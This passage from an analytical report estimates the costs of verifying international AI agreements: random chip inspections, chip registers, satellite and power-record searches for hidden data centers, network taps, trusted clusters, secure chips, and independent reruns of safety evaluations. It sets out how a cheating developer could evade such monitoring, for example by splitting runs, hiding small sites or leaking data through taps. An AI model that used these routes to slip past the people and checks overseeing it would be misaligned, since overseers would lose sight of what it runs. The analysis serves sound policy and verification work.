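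| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla-10T | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | – | 58 |

Raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 percent doubles the number of inspections needed, and lowering it from 90 to 50 percent cuts the number by 70 percent (our calculation).

### With today's chips

The research organization Epoch AI counts the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit suits Shavit's equation, which depends on the total speed of the chips. (Inspectors would have to choose faster chips more often, since a cheating developer would prefer them.)

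ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Epoch's world total as 20 million H100e, roughly the stock at the start of 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the latest annual growth at 2.6 times, which would bring the stock to about 50 million H100e by the end of the year (our extrapolation). Shavit's 10 million fast chips amount to 30 million H100e, so his guess about the future was a good one, and the world has probably passed it by now.

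According to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a typical AI data center has the computing power of around 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A data center of that size would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 90-day run at 40 percent utilization. We use that figure for a large current run because developers rarely publish how much compute their runs use. All the numbers in the table are our calculations.

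| Run to catch (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 20 million H100e | Inspections a year, 50 million H100e | Inspectors needed for 50 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,530,000 | 3,820,000 | 3,820 |
| 10²⁵ | 153,000 | 382,000 | 382 |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 73,000 | 182,000 | 182 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 5,100 | 12,700 | 13 |

Catching a run one-tenth the size takes ten times as many inspections. At $300,000 per inspector, inspections cost about $4 million a year when looking for runs of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $115 million for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and $1.1 billion for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Some proposed treaties would cover even smaller runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, one of which would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor them from 10²² FLOP. With 20 million H100s in the world, catching runs of 10²² FLOP would mean inspecting each chip more than seven times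 a year.

The cost of inspections keeps rising even if the threshold stays fixed. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the number of inspections needed to catch a run of any given size tripled too. If the stock grows 2.6 times again in 2027, the number of inspectors needed will rise from 382 to almost 1,000. A verifier could avoid this by raising the threshold as the stock grows, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

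A domestic regulator with one developer to watch has a much easier job. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips in 2025. We calculate that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on those chips would take about 13,000 inspections a year, enough work for 13 inspectors. However, OpenAI rents most of its chips, so the inspectors would also need access to the cloud companies' buildings.

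Two simplifications in these estimates roughly cancel out. Shavit assumes that a developer uses every chip at its full rated speed. At 40 percent utilization, the run needs 2.5 times as many chips or days, so the verifier needs only 40 percent as many inspections. But his speeds are for 16-bit numbers, and a developer can train about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the number of inspections needed.

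### What the inspector count leaves out

Inspections also cost the owner computing time. AI chips usually sit in servers of eight, so at $2 per chip-hour, a server idle for a day costs $384. For 382,000 inspections a year, that is $147 million, more than the inspectors cost. If the owner ships each server to a neutral site and goes without it for a week, the total is about $1 billion (our calculation). Inspecting all eight chips while the server is open would not help much, because they have usually worked on the same job.

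Snapshots slow down training too. The chips in a large run are synchronized, so when one stops to save a snapshot, the others may have to wait. If 100,000 chips each save a snapshot every ten days, the chips will pause 10,000 times a day in total. If each pause delays the whole run by one second, the developer loses almost three hours a day, which adds up to about $50 million over a 90-day run. Saving snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss to $5 million, but the verifier would need 3.7 times as many inspections (our calculation). Shavit suggests that a central server could coordinate the snapshots, though the owner might then swap the parameters before the signal reached the chip.

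The firmware is a bigger obstacle. Chips need a way to prove that they run an approved version and have not reverted to an older one. Nvidia has already used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. But Shavit warns that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features and that owners may be unable to add them. At the current growth rate, chips sold before the scheme began would still make up 38 percent of the world's capacity after one year and 15 percent after two (our calculation). Millions of old chips would therefore be outside the scheme, and a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,200 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

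AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognize training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips. The verifier could then say only that no forbidden run took place on the chips that owners let it monitor.

Nobody knows whether an inspector could realistically check 1,000 chips a year, which means four or five every working day, including the search for tampering. Shavit gives this pace as a plausible minimum, especially if owners bring the chips to a central place, and recommends practice inspections to get better cost estimates. If each chip takes a full day, an inspector can check about 220 a year, and the number of inspectors needed rises from 382 to more than 1,700. The estimate also excludes the people and computers needed to check the training records. Owners would have to keep records even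 of small runs, because a snapshot alone does not show how large the run was.

The detection probability applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold. Developers are allowed to use the first 10²⁵ FLOP, so only snapshots from the second 10²⁵ FLOP are evidence of a violation. The verifier can fix this by halving H, which doubles the number of inspections. Shavit thinks the gap may not matter much, because a model trained with less than twice the permitted compute is unlikely to be much better than a permitted one.

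Several owners could also split a run. If ten companies with 100,000 H100s each split a 10²⁵ FLOP run equally, auditing only one of them at the usual rate of 764 inspections a year would give a 21 percent chance of catching it. Inspecting all ten at that rate would bring the chance back to 90 percent (our calculation). Shavit therefore proposes treating all owners as a single large one, which means paying for inspections everywhere, including at companies nobody suspects.

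### Chips missing from the register

Random inspections cannot catch a run on chips that are not on the list, however many inspectors there are. To build the list, governments would have to follow each chip from the factory to its final owner. The industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Recording new chips would be mostly clerical work.

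Finding the chips already sold is harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100e into China through 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, and enough for some 200 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each (our calculation). It depends heavily on Epoch's guess about what share of smuggling becomes known (median 25 percent, range 10 to 80 percent).

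Spot checks are good at detecting missing chips. If 3 percent of the chips on a register had gone missing, 76 random inspections would have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one (our calculation). The inspections would not show where the chips went, a problem Nvidia faced at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did.

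Trade records cost little to search but miss a lot. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. By contrast, American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

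### Searching for undeclared data centers

Public information can identify the owners of most of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100e to specific companies. Much of the rest probably belongs to smaller firms that an investigator could identify, which leaves perhaps a million H100e unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch's catalog of large data centers, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15 percent of the stock.

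Satellites can search for data centers without the other country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which is unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters. An image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites use air-cooled equipment similar to that of hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Aircraft take sharper pictures, but they need access to the country's airspace and can still photograph only the outside of the building.

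Electricity records have a similar weakness. AI data centers tend to draw a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants. The verifier also needs the utility's help, and a site with its own generators may not show up in the utility's records.

Satellite images and power records give the verifier a list of suspect buildings, which inspectors then have to visit. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size of site with our calculation of how long a site that size would take to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. The last column assumes $50,000 per visit, roughly the cost of a small team for a week. The data center counts come from a 2023 survey by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim and are probably too low now.

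| Size of site | Power | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Visible from above? | Data centers at least this large | Cost of visiting each one once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | 29 days | Usually | 335–1,325 | $17–66 million |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | 290 days | Hard to tell from other buildings | 1,325–30,000 | $66 million–1.5 billion |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | 8 years | No | 10,000–30,000 | $0.5–1.5 billion |

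These costs cover only buildings that are known to be data centers. A hidden one would more likely look like a warehouse or a factory, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much power as the smallest site in the table. Visiting one million of them would cost $50 billion. No verifier would do that, so finding a site this small would depend on informers, intercepted messages and luck. Employees may be the best source, though smaller sites have fewer of them. A program that rewards and protects whistleblowers costs little compared with thousands of site visits.

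How much small hidden sites matter depends on the compute threshold. A site of 1,000 H100e, too small for satellites to detect reliably, can finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a year. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same site about 24 years, and a site of 10,000 H100e more than two. To finish in 90 days, the developer would have to hide about 100,000 H100e, at one site or several connected ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a single site of that size difficult to conceal, though they cannot rule it out. They also note that the 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection rests on one analysis of public images, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

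## What would monitoring equipment in data centers cost?

Inspecting a server reveals only the traces its chips have kept, but equipment installed in a data center could continuously record what the chips do. In the most detailed published estimate, the parts for network taps cost roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of the price of a data center. Stopping the chips for a few days could cost as much as the parts. Some of the other monitoring equipment does not exist yet.

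### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each a largely independent way to find out whether a developer or state follows the rules. A complete version of any one layer could in principle be enough on its own, but they recommend using several so that a cheat who evades one still has to evade the others. The last column is our summary of what each layer requires.

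| Layer | How it works | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Security functions in AI chips | The chip signs a record of what it ran | New chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between machines | Taps and a trusted cluster |
| Analog sensors | Meters record power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Sensors and a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Staff, rewards and protection |
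| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informers, intercepted messages and hacking | Intelligence staff |

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soon, but they work less well if only a few loyal employees know about the violation. The three technical layers could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters could get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

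### How a network tap works

Large AI jobs run on many chips that constantly exchange data, and instructions and results have to pass in and out of the building. A simple tap on an optical fiber uses a glass splitter to divert 5 or 10 percent of the light to the verifier's device, while the rest continues to its destination. This passive tap cannot change the traffic. An active tap receives the data and sends them on, which adds a short delay but lets the device remove signals hidden in the timing or addressing of messages.

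No developer would let a rival copy its data, so the tap sends the verifier only a hash of each piece of data and the time it passed, while the developer keeps the data itself. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the developer loads the matching data into a trusted cluster, which checks them against the declared work. The developer can put its own splitter on the tap's output to confirm that nothing but hashes leaves the building. With this check, the two sides would not need to set up a chip supply chain that both trust.

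### The price list

The detailed estimate comes from nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026. It uses a standard unit of 256 H100 chips in 32 servers, the design in xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Colossus 1 has 200,000 chips and cost about $9.3 billion, or roughly $12 million per 256-chip unit.

Taps at the edge of the data center, where its cables leave the building, are the cheapest. A unit answering users' questions at full capacity produces about 385,000 tokens a second. With formatting, each token takes up about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 0.77 gigabits per second. All the units in Colossus 1 together would send about 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, nacicankaya multiplies this by 100, which gives 150 links of 400 gigabits per second each. The links need about 300 transceivers, which convert light to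 electrical signals and back, at $450 each, and 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each, for a total of $885,000.

Storage traffic comes in bursts. A unit's 128 storage ports could together carry about 25,600 gigabits per second, but figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest average use of about 6 percent. The estimate allows for 12 percent, provided the developer does not saturate all its storage links at once. At that level, each unit needs three to six programmable chips, which cost $15,000 to $30,000, and light receivers, which cost another $20,000 to $30,000. Many short links use a type of fiber whose signal is too weak to split, so the transceivers on one stretch have to be replaced, which adds about $40,000.

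The links between units carry far more data, up to 200,000 gigabits per second for each unit, which is too much to store. The proposal would put a splitter on each of 256 links and use an optical switch to connect one link at a time, chosen at random, to a single programmable chip. The whole arrangement would cost about $25,000, including $10,000 to $15,000 for the switch. It would sample only 0.01 percent of the traffic, but if a hidden job accounted for 1 percent of the traffic on a fully loaded network, the equipment would still capture about 2 terabytes of that job's data every day (our calculation).

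The table scales the estimates to 200,000 chips. Apart from the edge taps, the totals are our calculations.

| Place | Parts for 256 chips | Parts for 200,000 chips | Share of the data center's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data center | – | $0.9 million | 0.01% |
| Storage network, suitable fiber | $35,000–60,000 | $27–47 million | 0.3–0.5% |
| Storage network, new transceivers needed | $75,000–100,000 | $59–78 million | 0.6–0.8% |
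| Links between units | $25,000 | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Links inside units, most expensive case | $180,000 | $141 million | 1.5% |

The note's appendix gives 0.6 to 0.75 percent for storage taps on suitable fiber, but the parts it lists add up to the lower figure in its main text. They reach the higher figure only if the new transceivers are included.

The owner of a data center with suitable fiber could tap its edge, its storage network and the links between its units for $48 million to $67 million. Spread over the life of the equipment, that is $12 million to $16 million a year by our calculation, which uses the annual factor of 0.24 that Epoch AI applies to servers and networks. An older model that Epoch AI cites, built around H100 servers, puts the owner's yearly cost for a data center at $10.8 million per megawatt. At that rate, a data center with 200,000 H100s would cost $2.8 billion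 a year if the chips draw about 260 megawatts, and the taps would add about 0.5 percent.

In Epoch AI's newer model, a one-gigawatt data center costs $8.5 billion a year. From the model's inputs, we calculate that electricity accounts for about $590 million of this, or 7 percent. The annual total rises from $7 billion to $13 billion if servers last three years instead of seven, and the taps cost less than that difference. But *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on research by the brokerage Bernstein, puts storage at only 1 to 1.5 percent of the budget, so tapping the storage network could cost between a fifth and a half as much as the storage itself.

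### What the price list leaves out

The estimate covers only parts. Installation, spares, software and the trusted cluster would cost extra, as would the cameras and guards needed to keep a developer from running a cable around the tap. Splitters also weaken the signal in every fiber on which they are installed. Data from Meta's network suggest that even a small loss of light would raise the failure rate across thousands of links, and one failed link can interrupt an entire training run.

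A full set of taps would also miss some traffic. Inside a rack, chips often communicate over copper wires, which a glass splitter cannot tap. Copper taps would need help from chip or switch makers and, nacicankaya estimates, at least a year of work before manufacturing could start. Nvidia's NVL72 system already connects 72 chips by copper, and nacicankaya predicts that a planned 576-chip rack could train what now counts as a leading model without any of that traffic reaching an optical tap. Google's pods can link more than 9,000 chips without any data leaving the pod.

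That makes the cheap taps at the edge more important, because a hidden job still needs instructions from outside and has to send its results out. Smuggling out a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 25 days through a hidden channel of 3 megabits per second. At 100 bits per second, the note's hoped-for capacity under a strict active tap, it would take about 2,000 years (our calculation). Whether a tap is useless or excellent therefore depends on how much hidden capacity it leaves, which nobody has measured. The note describes its own figures as "informed guesses at best".

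Parts may also run short. At one optical switch per 256 H100e, the 50 million H100e that we expect by the end of 2026 would need about 195,000 switches. Manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast for 2029 is a little over 50,000 a year, though newer forecasts are higher. The parts for storage taps and links between units would cost $12 billion to $17 billion worldwide (our calculation). That is probably too high, since chips are gaining speed faster than the links between them. The note proposes starting at the edge, adding storage taps within about a year, and tapping the links between chips over several years. (Its own totals for worldwide parts fit a stock of 100 million H100e rather than the 15 million it states.)

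### The trusted cluster

A log of hashes is useful only if there is somewhere to check it. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster for this, with computers that the verifier would supply, secure and operate in a room the developer controls. The developer would block radio signals, limit how much data can leave and search people on their way out.

The size of the cluster depends on how much work the verifier wants to repeat. Repeating 1 percent of the work of 100,000 chips takes about 1,000 chips of the same speed. At $12 million per 256 chips, those would cost about $48 million, compared with $24 million to $34 million for the taps (our calculation). Several data centers could share one cluster if their owners accepted the same operators.

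A verifier can most easily repeat a job on the same model of chip the developer used, but a rival state may have designed or tampered with that chip. The verifier could instead ask the developer to convert its software to run on other chips. It could also simulate the original chip, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much. At that rate, checking one hour of work on a chip that rents for $2 an hour would cost about $20,000.

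### Limits on links, meters and seals

Some equipment could restrict what a data center can do, without recording its data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider limits on the links between chips especially promising. Each group of, say, 128 chips would keep its fast internal connections but have only a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry answers to users but not the huge updates that chips exchange in a large training run.

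For a model with 405 billion parameters, one full exchange of updates transfers about 810 gigabytes. This would take 1.8 hours over a link of one gigabit per second, while a training step normally takes seconds. If developers learn to compress the exchange a hundredfold, it would take about a minute (our calculation), so better methods for training across distant sites would gradually weaken the limit.

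Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, but they don't estimate the cost. New data centers might even save money on switches, which account for about 3 percent of the budget in Bernstein's breakdown. The larger expense falls on the owner, who can no longer use the chips for training. Some ordinary services would suffer too. For example, DeepSeek has generated answers using groups of 18 servers, or 144 chips, which would not fit in a group of 128.

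Power meters and other sensors record how hard the chips are working. The verifier compares the readings with the declared jobs and looks for signs of undeclared work, such as excess power use or jobs that seem unnecessarily slow. At an assumed $100 each, one sensor per chip would cost $10 million for 100,000 chips, and one per 72-chip rack would cost about $140,000, but measurements per rack are less precise. If the verifier cannot account for 5 percent of the work in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the developer could hide a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, which is above the EU threshold (our calculation, at 40 percent utilization). Sensors alone are therefore better suited to rules with a high compute threshold.

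Seals and tamper-evident enclosures keep the owner from moving a sensor or rewiring a server undetected. They would probably cost more in labor than in materials. At the failure rate that Erben and colleagues cite, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 48 hardware faults a day. If every repair meant breaking a seal in front of an inspector, and one inspector could attend 1,000 repairs a year, the data center would need about 17.5 inspectors. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $5.3 million a year (our calculation). This is an upper estimate, because technicians can fix many faults without opening a server.

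### Replacing the chips

Chips with the right security functions could provide evidence of what they ran. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing keeps data and programs hidden even from the machine's operator. With both, a chip could sign a certificate showing which program and data produced a result. A stricter version would block forbidden jobs. Baker and colleagues expect such chips to give the most precise evidence, because outside devices can only infer what happens on a chip.

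Replacing 4 million H100s that are not secure enough would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, according to Baker and colleagues. We would treat that as the cost of replacing them immediately instead of waiting, because owners replace AI chips every few years anyway. At the current growth rate, most of the world's capacity would be new within two years of secure chips going on sale. The extra expense would then be for adding security functions to new chips and for retrofitting the remaining old ones or retiring them early.

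Any loss of speed would be a recurring cost. If security functions slowed a one-gigawatt data center by 1 percent, its owner would lose about $85 million of the $8.5 billion it spends each year (our calculation). According to nacicankaya, Confidential Computing on H100-generation chips measurably slows data transfers, and running it across a whole training cluster with little loss of speed will require Nvidia's Rubin generation or a later one. Encryption also makes the taps less useful, because the verifier needs the keys to interpret the copied data.

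Such functions have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a hardware flaw may require replacing the chips again. Separate devices avoid much of this risk because a verifier can replace a faulty $5,000 tap without replacing the $30,000 chip.

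### Development times

MIRI's cost judgments are qualitative. Scher and Thiergart rate each mechanism's feasibility and estimate how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" feasibility means the world basically knows how to do it. "Medium" means it needs some invention, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage that in a year. At $300,000 per expert, we calculate a research budget of up to $60 million for each medium-feasibility mechanism. This excludes the cost of manufacturing the equipment and of employing the thousands of people who might have to install it.

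| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data center | High | Under 2 years |
| Sensors for chip activity | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Secure areas on chips (as in Confidential Computing) | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Chips that stop working if someone tampers with them | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor attached to each AI chip (FlexHEG) | Medium | 2–5 years |
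| Data center trusted by both sides | Medium | 1–6 years |

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a sealed processor beside an AI chip that checks the chip's work and can block forbidden jobs. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. All their estimates assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of them.

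Many of the components are already on the market. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses dozens of tap devices built around programmable chips to record trading traffic. Companies sell taps and network cards for links of up to 400 gigabits per second, and a German network card built on similar programmable chips is approved for NATO secrets. Splitters, power meters and security cameras are ordinary products. Nvidia sells chips with Confidential Computing, although nobody has shown that they would withstand attacks by a hostile state.

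The combinations of parts that verification requires are much less advanced than the parts themselves. In April 2026, nacicankaya was still calling for a working prototype of a tap system for AI data centers, and thought a small one could use off-the-shelf parts. Active taps that remove hidden signals exist, but their designers assumed a single owner would trust them. Copper taps, FlexHEGs, trusted clusters shared by rival states, and chips that certify all their own work remain proposals. A buyer could order the parts for edge taps today, but would have to pay for the research to make them secure enough for two rivals.

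### The price of stopped chips

Delay can easily cost more than the monitoring equipment. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models a 100-megawatt American data center with recent Nvidia chips. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. At full capacity, it would take in nearly $200 million a month. Our daily figures show that the cost varies greatly with the kind of interruption.

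| Interruption at a 100-megawatt data center | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $1.5 million |
| Opening three months late | $2.0 million |
| Finished data center idle, valued at what it costs the owner | $2.3 million |
| Finished data center idle, valued at lost sales | $6.6 million |

When a data center opens late, the owner receives income later but also defers much of the spending, since the chips usually arrive near the end of construction. The data center still has its full working life. At the model's 6 percent discount rate, delaying $10 billion of value by one year costs $566 million, close to the published $550 million. The published figure therefore mostly reflects the time value of money and includes little or nothing for losses from falling behind a competitor. The daily cost of a three-month delay is higher partly because the model counts money by the year. Phillips-Robins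 and colleagues warn that this makes their results jump when a purchase moves from one year to the next.

When a short stoppage happens, the owner has already paid for the chips, and they become outdated just as quickly whether they run or not, so the lost hours can't be made up later. Switching the chips off saves electricity worth less than 5 percent of revenue in the model. The sales figure assumes that each chip rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time, and revenue is the least certain part of the model. An owner who can move customers to spare chips would lose less. That is why the range runs from $2.3 million to $6.6 million.

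Parts for the edge, storage and inter-unit taps would cost roughly $18 million to $26 million for 100 megawatts, if we scale the Colossus 1 estimate by power. Stopping the whole data center for three or four days to install them would cost about the same in lost sales. Installers could work on one rack at a time, at about $12,000 per rack per day, or wait until technicians shut down equipment for maintenance. There are fewer such chances during a large training run, because disconnecting a few chips can halt all the others.

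Adding the equipment during construction avoids the stoppage if the equipment is ready on time. If the two sides took three extra months to inspect and approve it, the delay would cost $178 million, seven to ten times as much as the parts. The verifier might pay for the taps, but the developer would bear nearly all the cost of the delay unless the agreement compensated the developer. A verifier that wants to keep the total cost down has good reason to get its devices approved before construction starts, even if that means paying more for each one.

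## What does it cost to run a safety evaluation again independently?

Checking a safety evaluation takes less equipment than monitoring chips, but more expert labor. If the test is ready to run and software can score it, repeating it may cost only a few hundred dollars. A new test with human comparison groups can cost hundreds of thousands, and a laboratory trial probably more than a million. Most published figures cover only the fee for using the model, which is often one of the smaller expenses.

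### Three ways to check a result

In the cheapest check, an auditor looks for mistakes in the developer's logs and methods, including the test questions, the model's answers and the scoring rules. A careful auditor may notice that the questions were too easy, or that the test software kept crashing and the developer counted each crash as proof that the model was harmless. But the developer supplies the logs and may have left out the worst runs or tested a different model.

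Repeating the test shows whether the reported score is authentic, provided the auditor gets the same model and software, but it also repeats any flaw in the design. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent $1,000 testing models on TAU-bench, a simulated airline help desk, with the official software. They then discovered that the software had been showing the models examples from the test. Running it again would have produced the same inflated scores. They found the error by searching the logs, which is cheaper than repeating the test.

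A new test costs the most, because someone has to write the tasks and find out how hard they are. It can measure a danger that the developer's test left out, and the developer cannot have prepared the model for it. But a different score on a new test does not show that the developer lied.

AI models can make log review much cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues had GPT-5 search 2,184 logs for errors and cheating. At 15 minutes per log and $100 an hour, a person would need 546 hours and cost $54,600. GPT-5 could read them all once for about $300 (our calculation, from the average length of the project's logs). When people checked samples of the problems GPT-5 flagged, 87 to 100 percent were real. Nobody measured how many problems it missed, which matters more in an audit.

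### The price of running the model

Developers usually charge for a model by the token, with one price for the text it reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The usage cost of an evaluation is:

usage cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved mathematics problems in which each model gets four attempts per problem and can write up to a million tokens per attempt. At $75 per million tokens, one model's output on 50 problems would cost at most 50 × 4 × $75 = $15,000 (our calculation).

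The formula gives less obvious results for agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Before each step, the software typically sends the model the whole record of the task so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the 200th, for a total of 20.1 million over all 200 steps. If it writes 500 tokens per step, it writes only 0.1 million in total.

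Testers such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have AI agents attack cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Suppose an auditor has ten networks and makes ten attempts on each. Kapoor and colleagues list prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, and GPT-5 cost $1.25 and $10. A 200-step attempt with Opus 4.1 that reads 20.1 million tokens and writes 0.1 million would cost $309, so 100 such attempts would cost $30,900.

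The table gives the cost of all 100 attempts. Many providers offer a discount, called caching, on text the model has recently read, and we assume this discount is 90 percent. We calculated all the amounts.

| Steps per attempt | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.1 with caching | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $7,950 | $1,270 | $680 | $120 |
| 200 | $30,900 | $4,040 | $2,610 | $370 |

Doubling the number of steps triples or quadruples the cost. Some agents shorten the record as they go, which saves money but may delete useful information.

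Published costs vary about as widely. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. The average cost of testing one agent ranged from $13 on a benchmark of scientific data analysis to over $450 on Online Mind2Web, in which agents use real websites. The researchers did not run Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The software that connects the model to its tools also had a large effect on cost. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 with one program cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their scores were only two percentage points apart.

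*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars, and a related benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. These benchmarks measure ordinary skills rather than dangerous ones, but an agent uses tokens in much the same way when it attacks a simulated network.

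### One attempt is rarely enough

A model can fail a task once and succeed the next time, so single runs make it hard for an auditor to compare two scores. Kapoor and colleagues mostly ran each agent only once, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, two honest runs can differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. Five attempts per task on both sides would reduce this to about 9 points, at five times the cost (our calculation).

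Rare successes are even more expensive to find. If a model breaks into a network in 5 percent of its attempts, the auditor needs to run 45 attempts for a 90 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once (our calculation).

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics test in which additional effort raised both the number of problems solved and the cost. The test measures capability rather than safety. It consists of 68 problems, associated with Paul Erdős, that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two problems and the other models solved none. Epoch AI puts the cost of this run at roughly $20,000. Its researchers then let Astra try again, often with larger budgets and different software. Astra solved three more problems, and the total cost of all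 attempts passed $220,000.

Much of the extra money went to failed attempts. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each time, but 172 attempts at 56 other problems all failed. Failed attempts are expensive because the model keeps working until it reaches the limit. The problem is worse for safety evaluations, because an auditor who confirms a developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous spends almost all the money on failed attempts.

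The $20,000 figure is probably too low. It matches 68 attempts at $300, but Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software used an older model's prices. Attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. At those prices, the run cost $36,000 to $38,000 (our calculation). Auditors who test unreleased models may have the same difficulty setting a budget.

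### Why falling token prices may not help

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the best models had become larger and wrote much more before answering. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost is ten times higher.

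Auditors mostly need to test the newest models, so they face the rising cost. At these rates, a $10,000 evaluation would cost $30,000 to $180,000 a year later (our calculation). We would not extend the trend much further, since it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified across all the models they studied stayed roughly constant over time. An auditor can save money by waiting, as the price of OpenAI's o3 fell 80 percent after its release. But a safety evaluation is most useful before a model is released.

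### Tasks, comparison groups and graders

Setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software that reduced the work to hours. At $100 an hour, a week of work costs $4,000, so setting up all nine benchmarks would have cost $36,000, almost as much as running the models (our calculation).

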